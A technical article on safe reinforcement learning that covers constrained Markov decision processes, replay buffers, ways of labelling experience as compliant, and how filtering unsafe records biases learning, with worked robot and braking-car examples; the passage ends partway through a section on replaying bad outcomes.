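# Safe reinforcement learning with constraint-filtered experience replay and constrained updates

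## Learning from stored experience under a safety constraint

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment (such as a robot's position and speed), takes an action, and receives a number, the reward, along with the next state. The agent chooses its actions using a rule called a policy. A policy may involve chance, so π(a|s) stands for the probability of taking action a in state s. Training changes the policy to maximize the total reward over an episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish.

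Rewards often come late. An action that yields no reward now may lead to a state where every later step yields a high reward, so many agents also learn a critic, which estimates the total future reward that follows from a given action in a given state. With a good critic, training can credit the early action without waiting for the episode to end.

An agent trained only to maximize reward can learn dangerous behavior. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that earns a high reward by driving fast, which makes a collision more likely. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second signal, the cost, which counts violations of a safety constraint. One family of methods uses the cost to control which experience the agent learns from. Some of these methods block unsafe actions before they enter the record, while others store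 safe and unsafe experience separately or train the policy only on experience that satisfied the constraint.

### The constrained Markov decision process

The usual model of a reinforcement learning task is the Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend on the current state and action and on nothing earlier. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost function c and a limit d, the cost budget. In the notation of *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Hybrid Action Spaces* (2026), the expected totals of reward and cost under a policy π are

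$$J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big],\qquad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

and the problem is

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le d.$$

The factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. Some work, such as *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), drops it and adds up the cost over a fixed number of steps. The two versions give the same cost for a task with a single decision.

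The budget limits an expected value, which is an average over many episodes, so any one episode may exceed it. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) gives the example of an industrial process whose temperature must stay below a maximum, where the model offers only a statistical guarantee and does not rule out individual violations. There is still a case for using the average. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018) argue in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* that in robot motion planning, resource allocation and finance, safety is more naturally defined over a whole trajectory (the sequence of steps in one episode) than over single states and actions.

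A small example shows how the budget works. A robot can reach its goal by two routes. The detour always earns a reward of 5 and never violates the constraint. The shortcut earns 10 nine times in ten, but one time in ten the robot violates the constraint, earns 0 and incurs a cost of 1. The detour therefore has an expected reward of 5 and an expected cost of 0, while the shortcut has an expected reward of 9 and an expected cost of 0.1.

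Let the budget be 0.05. A robot that always takes the shortcut has an expected cost of 0.1, twice the budget. If it takes the shortcut with probability q, its expected cost is 0.1q and its expected reward is 5(1 − q) + 9q = 5 + 4q. The budget requires q ≤ 1/2. Since reward rises with q, the best policy takes the shortcut exactly half the time, for an expected reward of 7.

An ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy without randomness, but adding a constraint removes that guarantee. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that with M constraints, some optimal policy uses at most M more actions than a non-random policy does. The robot has one constraint, and its best policy chooses randomly between two actions in one state.

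The need for a coin toss is also why designers cannot always fold the cost into the reward. If they subtract a penalty of λ for each unit of cost, the shortcut is worth 9 − 0.1λ and the detour 5, so the two are equal at λ = 40. The robot should always take the shortcut if λ is below 40 and always take the detour if it is above 40. At exactly 40, every mixture scores the same, including those that break the budget, so no penalty makes the half-and-half policy the single best choice. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) works through a two-state problem with the same structure and rejects the simple penalty for the same reason. It also concedes that randomness is hard to defend in practice, since a company may have to explain why it treated one customer or car differently from another. Banning randomness would lower the robot's reward from 7 to 5.

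### Constraints that hold at every step

Some constraints do not tolerate averaging. Zhao and colleagues mention a robot holding a glass, which may let go only when the glass stands on a stable surface; one mistake and the task has failed for good. For such cases they define a state-wise constraint, which every transition must satisfy:

$$C(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\le w\quad\text{for every step }t.$$

A transition here is one step of experience: the state, the action, the reward, the cost and the next state. Under a state-wise constraint with w below 1, the robot with two routes may never take the shortcut, because any positive probability of choosing it leaves some chance of a violation. The best permitted reward is therefore 5, which is 2 units less than under the budget of 0.05. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, find the same trade-off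 across the field, with constraints that must hold with certainty usually giving more safety and less reward.

The chance constraint, which limits the probability that an episode contains any violation, lies between these two. Wachi and colleagues relate it to the budget using the fact that the probability of at least one unsafe step never exceeds the expected number of unsafe steps. An undiscounted budget of 0.05 on the count therefore also keeps the probability at or below 5%. However, a limit on the probability does not guarantee the same limit on the count. A policy that violates the constraint in 1% of episodes, twenty times in each, has a violation probability of 0.01 but an expected count of 0.2. The two numbers are the same for the two-route robot, which can violate the constraint at most once per episode.

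Under state-wise constraints, an agent must also look ahead, because the cause of a violation can come well before the violation itself. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) studies four-legged robots, where a slight scuff of the foot may do no immediate harm but still lead to a fall several steps later. Many systems therefore train a safety critic alongside the reward critic. The safety critic estimates future violations, or the chance of avoiding them, and learns about danger only from recorded experience.

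### The replay buffer

The replay buffer stores past transitions. *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2020) describes the common design, a fixed-size memory, often of one million transitions, in which each new transition replaces the oldest. At regular intervals, the training procedure draws a batch from the buffer and uses it to update the networks. The simplest scheme samples all transitions with equal probability. Prioritised replay favours transitions for which the critic's prediction was far off.

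*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons for storing past experience. Consecutive steps resemble one another, which is bad for training neural networks, and sampling at random from the store reduces this resemblance. Old situations stay in the training data, so the agent is less likely to lose skills it has not used lately. And when the environment is slow, each step can be used for several updates. This reuse has become more important over time. The standard setting that Fedus and colleagues took as their baseline makes one update for every four steps, whereas *Scalable Strategies for Continual Learning with Replay* (2025) reports that four or more updates per step are now common among the best agents. This increase, at least sixteenfold, gives each record that a filter admits or excludes more influence on training.

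Even without a safety filter, the contents of the buffer affect what an agent learns. Fedus and colleagues trained Rainbow, an agent for Atari video games, on 14 games, separately varying the size of the buffer and the age of its oldest records. With a buffer of one million transitions, reducing the maximum age from the standard 250,000 updates to 25,000 raised median performance by 16.9%, while increasing it to 2.5 million lowered median performance by 56.8%. Fresher data was generally better, but in two games with very rare rewards, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, agents with a large buffer did worse without their older records. Safety violations are often rare too, so an agent learning to avoid them may also need older records.

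For the two-route robot, a thousand runs of the best policy would on average leave these records:

| What happened | Records | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 500 | 5 | 0 |
| Shortcut without violation | 450 | 10 | 0 |
| Shortcut with violation | 50 | 0 | 1 |

The rewards add up to 7,000 and the costs to 50, which gives the averages of 7 and 0.05 again.

### On-policy and off-policy learning

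An on-policy method learns only from data that its current policy has just produced, so it collects new data after each update and does not keep a replay buffer. An off-policy method can also learn from the actions of other policies, including earlier versions of its own. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe the typical replay buffer as a mixture of samples from every policy since the start of training. They distinguish both methods from offline learning, in which the agent trains on a fixed dataset and does not act until training is over. Offline training itself cannot cause an accident, but the agent can still cause one when it acts on the finished policy.

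Off-policy methods differ in how they use stored transitions. In the actor-critic algorithm that Levine and colleagues describe, the critic learns from the whole transition. It moves its estimate for the stored state and action towards the stored reward plus its own estimate for the next state, assuming that the current policy will choose the next action. The policy update takes only the states from the buffer. The current policy proposes new actions for those states, and the update makes the actions that the critic rates highly more probable. Stored actions therefore affect the policy only through the critic, and the pseudocode includes the warning "do not use actions in the buffer!" In imitation learning, by contrast, the policy learns to reproduce the stored actions. Removing a bad action from the data gives an imitation learner one less example to copy, but it also deprives an actor-critic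 method of evidence about what that action leads to.

Learning from old data leads to distribution shift, a difference between the states and actions in the training data and those the agent encounters later. This shift appears as soon as an agent uses replay. *Optimality Inductive Biases and Agnostic Guidelines for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that the critic trains on actions from a mixture of past policies but must also evaluate the current policy's actions. In offline learning, the gap can grow without limit because no new data arrives to correct it. The critic's estimates can be badly wrong outside the support of the data, which is the set of state-action pairs it contains.

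Levine and colleagues illustrate how small errors can compound with an agent that learns from examples of the best action in every recorded state and errs with probability ε on states like those in the data. Over an episode of H steps, the best general bound on its mistakes grows with H²ε, because one error can take the agent into unfamiliar states where it keeps making errors. If the agent can also gather correct examples in the states its own policy visits, the bound grows only with Hε. For 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, ignoring constants, the first bound is 100 mistakes and the second is 1.

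The age of a record is only a rough guide to how well it fits the current policy. *Headroom-Drift Replay* (2026) adds replay to GRPO, a method for training language models that scores several answers to the same prompt against one another. Before reusing old answers, the method checks how far the policy has drifted since generating them. Older groups of answers failed this check more often, but some of the newest also failed, so the method measures drift directly.

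### Where a filter can act

A filter can intervene at four points between action and update. Before execution, a safety filter, or shield, can replace or forbid an unsafe action, which prevents both the accident and its record. Data filters act at the other three points and affect only how recorded experience is stored and used. At storage, a rule can discard a transition or assign it to a particular buffer. At sampling, a rule can set how often each kind of transition enters a training batch. In the policy update, a rule can exclude a transition from the policy's training while the critics still learn from it. Many methods also limit the update itself, so that the new policy stays close to the old one or within the cost budget.

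A single system often combines several of these methods. In Ju and colleagues' system, a safety layer corrects the robot's action before execution. Each transition is then stored in a safe or an unsafe buffer, depending on whether a failure follows within a set number of steps, and each batch draws a fixed share from each buffer. *Biased-Attention Guided Risk Prediction for Safe Decision-Making at Unsignalized Intersections* (2025) applies a similar scheme to driving. It stores episodes that end in a collision in a separate buffer and draws half of every batch from it.

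The effect of a filter depends on where it is applied and on which component learns from the filtered data: the policy, the reward critic or the safety critic. Ju and colleagues' system uses its two buffers to train the safety critic. The policy learns by PPO, an on-policy method that keeps each update small, and the stored failures affect it only through the safety critic's outputs. Another system could build the same two buffers and train its policy on only the safe one.

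In the two-route robot example, each component would learn correctly from the thousand unfiltered records. A reward critic would average the 500 shortcut records to 9 and the detour records to 5. A safety critic would estimate a violation rate of 0.1 for the shortcut, from 50 violations in 500 records, and zero for the detour. A policy that simply imitated the records would take the shortcut half the time, which is the best possible rate under this budget.

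## How experience is judged compliant

A data filter needs a rule for deciding which experience satisfied the constraint. The rule may apply to one transition, a whole trajectory, or a state and what can happen after it. The same step can pass one rule and fail another. In the formulas below, the label y = 1 means compliant and y = 0 means not compliant.

### Single transitions and whole trajectories

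The simplest rule checks each transition separately:

$$y_t=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c(s_t,a_t)=0,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This label is available immediately, but it ignores what happens later. A car with speed v and deceleration a needs v²/(2a) metres to stop, so a car that drives towards a wall at 20 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s² needs 400/10 = 40 m. If it starts braking fully 30 m from the wall, it still hits the wall two seconds later at 10 m/s. The collision is certain at 30 m, but the car has not touched anything yet, so its present transition has a cost of zero and a label of 1.

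Suppose the driver starts 100 m from the wall, holds 20 m/s until the car is 30 m away, and then brakes fully. At ten steps per second, the episode has 55 transitions, and the car hits the wall in the last one. A one-step filter drops that transition and keeps the other 54, including 23 that begin when it is already too late to brake and avoid the crash. A policy that imitated the remaining data would also brake at 30 m and crash.

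A trajectory rule adds up the cost of the whole episode and compares it with a threshold d:

$$y(\tau)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \sum_{t} c(s_t,a_t)\le d,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With d = 0, all 55 transitions are labeled 0. That removes the late braking, but also the first 30 transitions, after which the car could still have stopped. A positive threshold can also label unsafe steps compliant. If d is 25, an episode with 20 violations is compliant, and so are the 20 steps that caused them. Some imitation methods choose training examples by such a threshold, which, unlike the cost budget, applies to each trajectory separately.

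### The next H steps

A horizon label lies between these two rules. It covers a fixed number of steps after the current state:

$$y_t^{(H)}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if no violation occurs within the next } H \text{ steps},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Ju and colleagues use this label for their walking robots, with a fall as the violation. They trust an unsafe label less when the fall came later, so they weight it in training by γ^n, where n is the number of steps before the fall and γ is at most 1. With γ = 0.95, a state 5 steps before a fall would have a weight of 0.77, and a state 20 steps before it would have a weight of 0.36. Safe labels always have a weight of 1.

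The horizon must be long enough to cover the delay between losing control and the violation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) calls a state irrecoverable if it is not yet a violation but every sequence of actions leads to one. It assumes that a violation always follows an irrecoverable state within some fixed number of steps, H*. For a car, H* is at most the time it needs to stop completely, which at 20 m/s is four seconds, or 40 steps.

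The table applies the different rules to the driver who brakes at 30 m.

| Distance to wall | Steps until crash | One transition | Whole trajectory, d = 0 | H = 20 | H = 40 | Could the car still stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 55 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 60 m | 35 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| 36 m | 23 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| 30 m | 20 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

With H = 20, the label at 36 m is wrong because the crash is 23 steps away. H = 40 corrects that error but also labels the state at 60 m unsafe, although the car could have stopped from there with 20 m to spare. A horizon of 24 would give the correct label at every distance for this driver, but for a driver who never brakes it would also label states between 40 and 48 m unsafe. The best horizon therefore depends on how the agent behaves after the state being labelled.

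Ju and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they trained a robot on flat ground and tested it under stronger pushes, on both flat and uneven terrain. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, gave the best compromise. A horizon of 50 tended to do worse, which they attribute to noisier labels and a safety critic that became too cautious. The critic's frequent corrections lowered the reward and sometimes the success rate.

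### Feasibility over an unlimited horizon

A feasible state is one from which the constraint can still hold at every later step. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe the constraint with a function h that is zero or negative when a state satisfies it. In a system without randomness, the label is

$$y(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if some policy } \pi \text{ keeps } h(s_{t+i})\le 0 \text{ for all } i\ge 0,\text{ starting from } s_t=s,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

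*FAITH* (2026) uses the same definition for high-dimensional systems, where h also measures how severe a violation is. For the car, the label is 1 whenever the distance to the wall is at least v²/10.

A state can be feasible, meaning that some policy can stay safe from it, even though the current policy will crash. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) defines a separate feasible set for each policy, containing the states from which that policy stays safe with probability 1. For example, the car is in a feasible state at 60 m, but that state is outside the feasible set of a driver who waits until 30 m to brake. Yang and colleagues prove that a policy's feasible region lies inside the largest possible one. In their emergency-braking task, a learned policy's region expanded between 50 and 10,000 training steps.

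This difference matters for a replay buffer because the buffer holds data from many past policies. A label that describes what one policy did can become outdated as training improves the policy, but one that describes what any policy could do stays correct unless the environment changes.

### Where the labels come from

Most labels start from a cost signal, which a simulator or sensor sends when a violation occurs. A program can then work backwards through the episode to label earlier states. It can assign a horizon label only after a violation occurs or H steps have passed. No finite recording can confirm that a state is safe forever, so feasibility labels need another source.

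One option is to check compliance formally, using the system's equations. Yang and colleagues describe the control invariant set, a set of states in which some action always keeps the system inside the set. If every state in the set also satisfies the constraint, the system can remain safe indefinitely. The rule that the car's distance must be at least v²/10 defines such a set, since full braking keeps the car inside it. This approach gives strict guarantees, but it usually requires known dynamics and few dimensions, and the set may exclude many safe states. Reachability analysis can find the largest feasible set, but its computation also scales poorly.

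The alternative is to learn the boundary from data. *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives examples of functions that are zero exactly where a policy is feasible, including the discounted total of future violations and the constraint decay function, which shrinks as the first violation moves further away. An agent can learn such functions from transitions without knowing the dynamics, much as it learns a reward critic. Yang and colleagues warn that the learned versions lose the strict guarantee because limited data and imperfect training shift the boundary.

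Hao and colleagues measured that shift in a braking task. They simulated maximum braking from a dense grid of distances and speeds to find the true boundary, then compared it with the boundary their network had learned. The two agreed closely over most of the grid, but the errors were larger in states the agent had rarely visited. Such errors are a particular concern for safety labels because a cautious agent collects little data near the limit.

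*SAC-Loco* (2025) tests recovery directly in a four-legged robot. Whenever the robot fails, the procedure saves the failure state and the 150 observations before it. It trains a recovery policy from these saved states, then runs the policy from each one and records whether the robot recovers. A safety critic learns from the resulting labels. Applied to the car, this test would correct the label at 60 m, because a recovery policy that braked at once would stop in time. A failed recovery is weaker evidence than a successful one, since a better policy might have succeeded.

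### What wrong labels do

A false "safe" label lets dangerous experience into the training data. An imitation learner may then copy the action that caused the danger, and a safety critic may learn to underestimate risk. If the agent continues to collect data, it may eventually record an accident that corrects the estimate. An offline learner collects no new data before deployment, so it cannot correct the estimate this way.

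A false "unsafe" label removes useful experience or makes the agent avoid a safe state. This error can persist because an agent that avoids the state never collects evidence against the label. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) shows that overestimating risk can stop an agent from learning. In a small grid world, an agent had to cross an island without entering the water. After early penalties, it assigned low values to every state and moved back and forth between two or three squares near the start. When its input also included the distance to the nearest water, it learned the best route.

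A filter can have the same error rate on safe and unsafe states, yet produce accepted data that are mostly correct and rejected data that are mostly mislabeled. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 states are unsafe and that a classifier labels 5% of each group wrongly. It accepts 5 unsafe states and 9,405 safe ones, so almost all the accepted data are correct. It rejects 95 unsafe states and 495 safe ones, so 84% of the "unsafe" labels are wrong. A policy trained on the accepted data might do well, but a safety critic that took its unsafe examples from the rejected data would learn mostly from safe states. The 5 unsafe states that were accepted could still matter if they all came from the same dangerous situation.

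### Counting the steps to a violation

Mani and colleagues replace the yes-or-no label with a number. When an episode ends, each state receives the number of actions that the agent took before reaching an unsafe state. If the agent reached none, every state receives the maximum, a safety horizon of 40 or 80 steps depending on the task. A neural network, the steps-to-cost model, learns the probability of each distance from the state alone. Its training loss for a state s with recorded distance δ is

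$$L=-\log p_\delta(s),$$

where p_δ(s) is the predicted probability of that distance. In practice the model groups distances into bins of four steps.

The network's whole output becomes an extra input to the policy. The method therefore does not remove dangerous experience, and it can represent disagreement between episodes. For example, if some drivers brake at 60 m and others crash, the network can assign probability to both outcomes. The network learns from recent experience across several versions of the policy, and the oldest records drop out as the buffer fills.

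The researchers added this model to several existing algorithms and averaged the results over five training runs. The table gives the results for constrained policy optimization (CPO), which limits the expected cost at each policy update. The tasks are turning a pen with a robotic hand, driving in traffic, and solving two navigation problems.

| Task | Performance, CPO | Performance, with steps to cost | Safety, CPO | Safety, with steps to cost |
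|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | Return 4,154 | Return 7,176 | 6,667 failures | 4,797 failures |
| Driving | 8.8% success | 47% success | Total cost 2,715 | Total cost 1,997 |
| Reaching a goal | Return 6.25 | Return 11.63 | 1.61 cost per 100 steps | 1.49 cost per 100 steps |
| Pressing buttons | Return 0.91 | Return 2.21 | 1.64 cost per 100 steps | 1.53 cost per 100 steps |

Performance improved more than safety in the navigation tasks, and the driving result varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points. With another algorithm, CRPO, driving success rose from 22% to 53%, while total cost fell only from 2,966 to 2,889. The extra input seems to help agents learn the task without becoming too cautious, but its effect on violations seems smaller and less consistent.

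Training the steps-to-cost model only on the current policy's episodes helped CPO, but less than training it on episodes from a mixture of recent policies, which supports using older data. A single estimate of future violation did not help. Mani and colleagues attribute this to CPO's cost critic, which already supplies that information.

They also point out that an agent at the start of a long one-way track to danger may have no escape, but the model rates the state as safe because the recorded distance is large. The car at 36 m has the same problem with a horizon of 20. Counting steps gives more detail within the horizon but cannot detect danger beyond it.

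### When only the whole trajectory has a label

Sometimes no cost signal exists, and a person has to judge the agent's behavior. Labelling every step takes a lot of work, so researchers may ask for one label per trajectory and try to infer which steps were responsible. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) turns this into a classification problem over single states with noisy labels. The labels are noisy because each step gets the label of its whole trajectory. Suppose an episode has 1,000 steps and a budget of 25 violations. If 26 steps violate the constraint, the other 974 are wrongly labelled unsafe, and if 25 do, those 25 are wrongly labelled safe.

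Comparing many trajectories can reduce this noise, since harmless steps also occur in safe episodes. Low and Kumar (2025), in *TRACES*, use such comparisons when both the cost function and the budget are unknown. Their method, TraCeS, learns the probability P_t that a trajectory is still safe after step t. The score of each step is the ratio of the probabilities after and before it, and the scores multiply to give the probability for the whole trajectory:

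$$P_{T-1}=\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} z_t,\qquad z_0=P_0,\qquad z_t=\frac{P_t}{P_{t-1}}\ \text{ for } t\ge 1.$$

If the probability stays at 0.9 during one step and then falls to 0.3, the scores are 1 and 1/3, and the model attributes the drop to the second step. The model caps each score at 1, so later good behavior cannot make an unsafe trajectory safe again. This cap suits any task whose costs are never negative.

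Low and Kumar first tried a more direct model that estimates a cost for each step and a budget for the total. However, adding the same constant to the budget and the total cost leaves the prediction unchanged, so trajectory labels cannot determine either number. In a hopping task with a true budget of 25, agents trained with this model had an average cost of 284, compared with 17 for agents trained with TraCeS.

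Across 12 simulated control tasks, TraCeS kept the average cost within the budget of 25, though this sometimes reduced its reward. On a running task called HalfCheetah, its reward was 21% lower than that of PPO-Lagrangian, a method given the true cost and budget. Before training the policy, the researchers trained the safety model on existing data to about 95% accuracy, then kept updating it as the policy changed. A script generated all the labels from the true costs, so the experiments do not measure the effect of human labeling mistakes.

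The inferred blame was only partly accurate. TraCeS correctly assigned little blame to long stretches without violations, but the blame usually peaked in the five steps after the total passed 25, even though each earlier violation had used just as much of the budget. This may be good enough for keeping the total low, because avoiding any one violation lowers it by the same amount. But a filter that used these scores to sort single transitions could keep many of the first 25 violations and discard the next one.

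## When training only on compliant experience yields a compliant policy

Even if every label is correct, a policy trained only on compliant experience can be unsafe, because it can reach a state for which the remaining data contain no safe action or choose an action that is not in the data. A short proof by induction gives the conditions that rule out both failures.

### A proof by induction

Let K be the set of state-action pairs left after filtering, and call an action retained in state s if the pair (s, a) belongs to K. Suppose that the first state of every episode has a retained action and that three conditions hold:

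1. The label tracks feasibility: a retained action causes no violation and leads only to feasible states.
2. K is closed: every state that a retained action can lead to, however unlikely, either ends the episode or has a retained action of its own.
3. The policy stays within the support of the retained data: π(a|s) > 0 only when (s, a) belongs to K.

If the first state has a retained action, every retained action leads to a state that also has one, and the policy always takes a retained action when one is available, then no episode contains a violation. The policy's first action is retained, so it causes no violation and leads to another state with a retained action. The same reasoning applies to every later step.

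*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) uses this induction for agents whose actions a program checks before execution. The program approves an action only if every state it could lead to satisfies the constraint and has an approved action. It may reject safe actions but must never approve an unsafe one. A data filter can likewise delete safe actions by mistake without breaking the guarantee, as long as K stays closed, but keeping one unsafe action can break it. If K contains every action that keeps the state feasible, restricting the policy to K rules out no safe policy, so it reduces reward no more than the constraint itself does.

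The first two conditions overlap. If K is closed and no retained action causes a violation, every state in K must be feasible, since the retained actions provide a way to stay safe. But a designer can rarely confirm closure from a finite dataset, because closure depends on every state an action could lead to, including unrecorded ones. A feasibility label from another source, such as the system's equations, can supply the missing information.

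### Closure in recorded data

When the driver brakes 30 m from the wall, a one-step filter drops only the last of the 55 transitions. The state just before the crash then has no retained action, so the dataset is not closed. One way to fix this is to work backwards, deleting every action that leads to a state without a retained action, until there are none left to delete. If the buffer holds only this episode, this deletes all 55 transitions.

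Suppose the buffer also holds an episode in which a second driver approaches at the same speed, brakes fully at 60 m and stops 20 m from the wall. The state at 60 m now has two recorded actions. The procedure deletes the first driver's last 35 transitions and then stops, because braking at 60 m is still available. Under a policy restricted to the remaining data, the car drives at 20 m/s until it is 60 m from the wall and then brakes. It could safely have waited until 40 m, but no recorded driver braked there.

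In a deterministic environment, where each action has one possible result, this pruning is unnecessary if the filter keeps only complete episodes without violations. Each step then leads to the next step of the same episode, which the filter has also kept. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call data with this property coherent. They prove that if coherent data from a deterministic environment include the start state, at least one policy uses only recorded state-action pairs, and the data give the exact value of any such policy for every reward function. The same result holds with cost in place of reward, so if every retained transition has zero cost, any policy that keeps to those transitions also has zero true cost.

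This result is weaker in practice for two reasons. First, recording may stop at a time limit. If the car is 36 m from the wall and still at full speed at that point, the episode counts as compliant even though a crash is certain. Second, when states are continuous, an agent almost never meets exactly the same state twice, so its policy has to generalize from similar states and satisfies the third condition only approximately. A policy that leaves K with probability 0.1% at each step has only a 37% chance of staying inside it for 1,000 steps.

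Randomness is a bigger problem. One record is enough to learn where a deterministic action leads, but Fujimoto and colleagues note that a random environment may require infinitely many. If an action causes a violation 1% of the time, there is a 37% chance that 100 records of it contain no violation, in which case K appears closed when it is not. Collecting more data reduces this risk, unless the filter deletes the violations as they arrive.

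### Filters that change the transition probabilities

Whether a filter distorts what the data imply about an action depends on the information it uses. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the next state s′ among the transitions that the filter keeps is

$$P(s'\mid s,a,\text{kept})=\frac{p(s'\mid s,a)\,P(\text{kept}\mid s,a,s')}{\sum_{\bar s}p(\bar s\mid s,a)\,P(\text{kept}\mid s,a,\bar s)}.$$

If the filter uses only the state and the action, it keeps a transition with a probability k(s, a) that does not depend on s′. This factor cancels when the distribution over next states is normalized, which leaves p(s′|s, a). The filter therefore changes how often an action appears in the data, and may remove it completely, but does not change the distribution of next states that follow it.

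A filter that keeps experience with the label y = 1 often uses the outcome too. The formula then becomes

$$P(s'\mid s,a,y=1)=p(s'\mid s,a)\,\frac{P(y=1\mid s,a,s')}{P(y=1\mid s,a)}.$$

Outcomes with a better-than-average chance of compliance become more frequent in the data, and outcomes that always violate the constraint disappear. In a deterministic environment the fraction equals 1, because only one next state is possible.

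For the robot with two routes, the filter raises the apparent probability of a successful shortcut from 0.9 to 1. Suppose the designers subtract a penalty of 100 for each violation. The shortcut is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, and the robot should take the detour, which is worth 5. But once the filter has deleted the violations, every remaining shortcut record has a reward of 10, so the reward critic values the shortcut at 10. Raising the penalty would not help, since no remaining record includes it. A safety critic trained on the same data would estimate the violation rate at zero, because every remaining record has a cost of zero.

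The same deletion helps slightly if the policy only imitates the data. Of the 950 remaining records, 450 are shortcuts, so the imitating policy takes the shortcut 47.4% of the time instead of 50%, and its violation rate falls from 5% to 4.7%. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that exactly imitating the actions in successful trajectories never lowers the probability of success. But successful trajectories also contain "lucky draws" from the environment, which the new policy cannot reproduce, so the policy's actual success rate is lower than that of its training data, except in deterministic settings such as text generation.

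The harm from filtering out unlucky episodes depends on the size of the losses they contain. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a game with one action that always pays 1 and two gambles. One of the gambles pays 1 half the time but has an average payoff of −2.5. If the data contain all three actions equally often, a policy that imitates only the episodes that paid 1 chooses this gamble a third of the time. It receives a payoff of 1 in five sixths of episodes, compared with half in the original data, which agrees with Russo's result. Yet its average payoff is −0.17, because the losses that the filter removed from the data still occur when the policy acts.

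Paster and colleagues prove that a policy trained this way reliably achieves an outcome only if selecting for that outcome leaves the transition probabilities unchanged. Their method, ESPER, therefore groups trajectories by behavior, trains the groups to contain no information about chance events, and labels each trajectory with its group's average result. In the gambling game, ESPER earned the maximum average payoff of 1, while a policy conditioned on individual results earned −0.02. For the robot, ESPER would give all 500 shortcut records the same violation rate of 0.1, so a filter could keep or reject the shortcut as a whole.

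Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, derives the same distortion from a different starting point. In that framework, the agent asks which actions are likely given that every step turned out well, where the probability of a good step grows exponentially with its reward. The calculation conditions the environment on success along with the actions. In a single decision, it values an action at the logarithm of the expected value of e^r, which for the shortcut with a penalty of 100 is

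$$\ln\left(0.9\,e^{10}+0.1\,e^{-100}\right)\approx 9.89.$$

Levine explains that an agent with some imagined influence over its environment would use it to "remove unlikely but extremely bad outcomes of risky actions". The remedy is to fix the transition probabilities at their true values and let only the policy change. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise treats this optimism as an artifact of the calculation.

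The bias can also enter a system that has no explicit safety filter. *Arrive and Survive* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) found it in contrastive reinforcement learning, which trains robots to reach goals. For each recorded action, the method draws a later state from the same episode and treats it as a goal the action helped to reach. It chooses the delay at random, with shorter delays more likely. If L steps remain before the robot falls, the delay ends before the fall with probability 1 − γ^L. The standard version draws only from states before the fall and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. With γ = 0.99, this multiplies their weight by 10.5 when 10 steps remain but by only 1.01 when 500 do. Actions shortly before a fall therefore seem far more useful than they are.

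Li and colleagues prove that the rescaling can overestimate the value of an action but never underestimate it. Some of the robots trained this way reached the goal and fell immediately afterwards. Li and colleagues correct the estimate by restoring the missing probability of survival. A small network learns this probability from a signal that marks only whether a failure ended the episode. Across twelve simulated tasks, the correction consistently improved survival, and robots spent at least as much time at the goal as before, with large gains in nine tasks.

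Filtering on state and action avoids this problem only if the recorded state includes everything that influenced both the action and its result. *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example of an expert who takes a short route past lava only when the wind is favorable. If the records omit the wind, moving forward never leads into the lava in the data, but a learner that moved forward in any wind would sometimes end up there. A human supervisor who approves risky actions using information that the agent lacks could make the data misleading in the same way, even without deleting any records.

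### Replaying the worst outcomes more often

Instead of deleting bad outcomes, an algorithm can repeat them. Szlak and Shamir (2021), in *Replay For Safety*, use this idea to make an agent avoid risky actions without changing its objective. Their algorithm builds on Q-learning, which keeps a table with an estimated value Q(s, a) for each state and action. After a transition to s′ with reward r, it updates one entry:

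$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right].$$

The learning rate α controls the size of the change. Taking the maximum assumes that the agent will choose the best available action at the next step.

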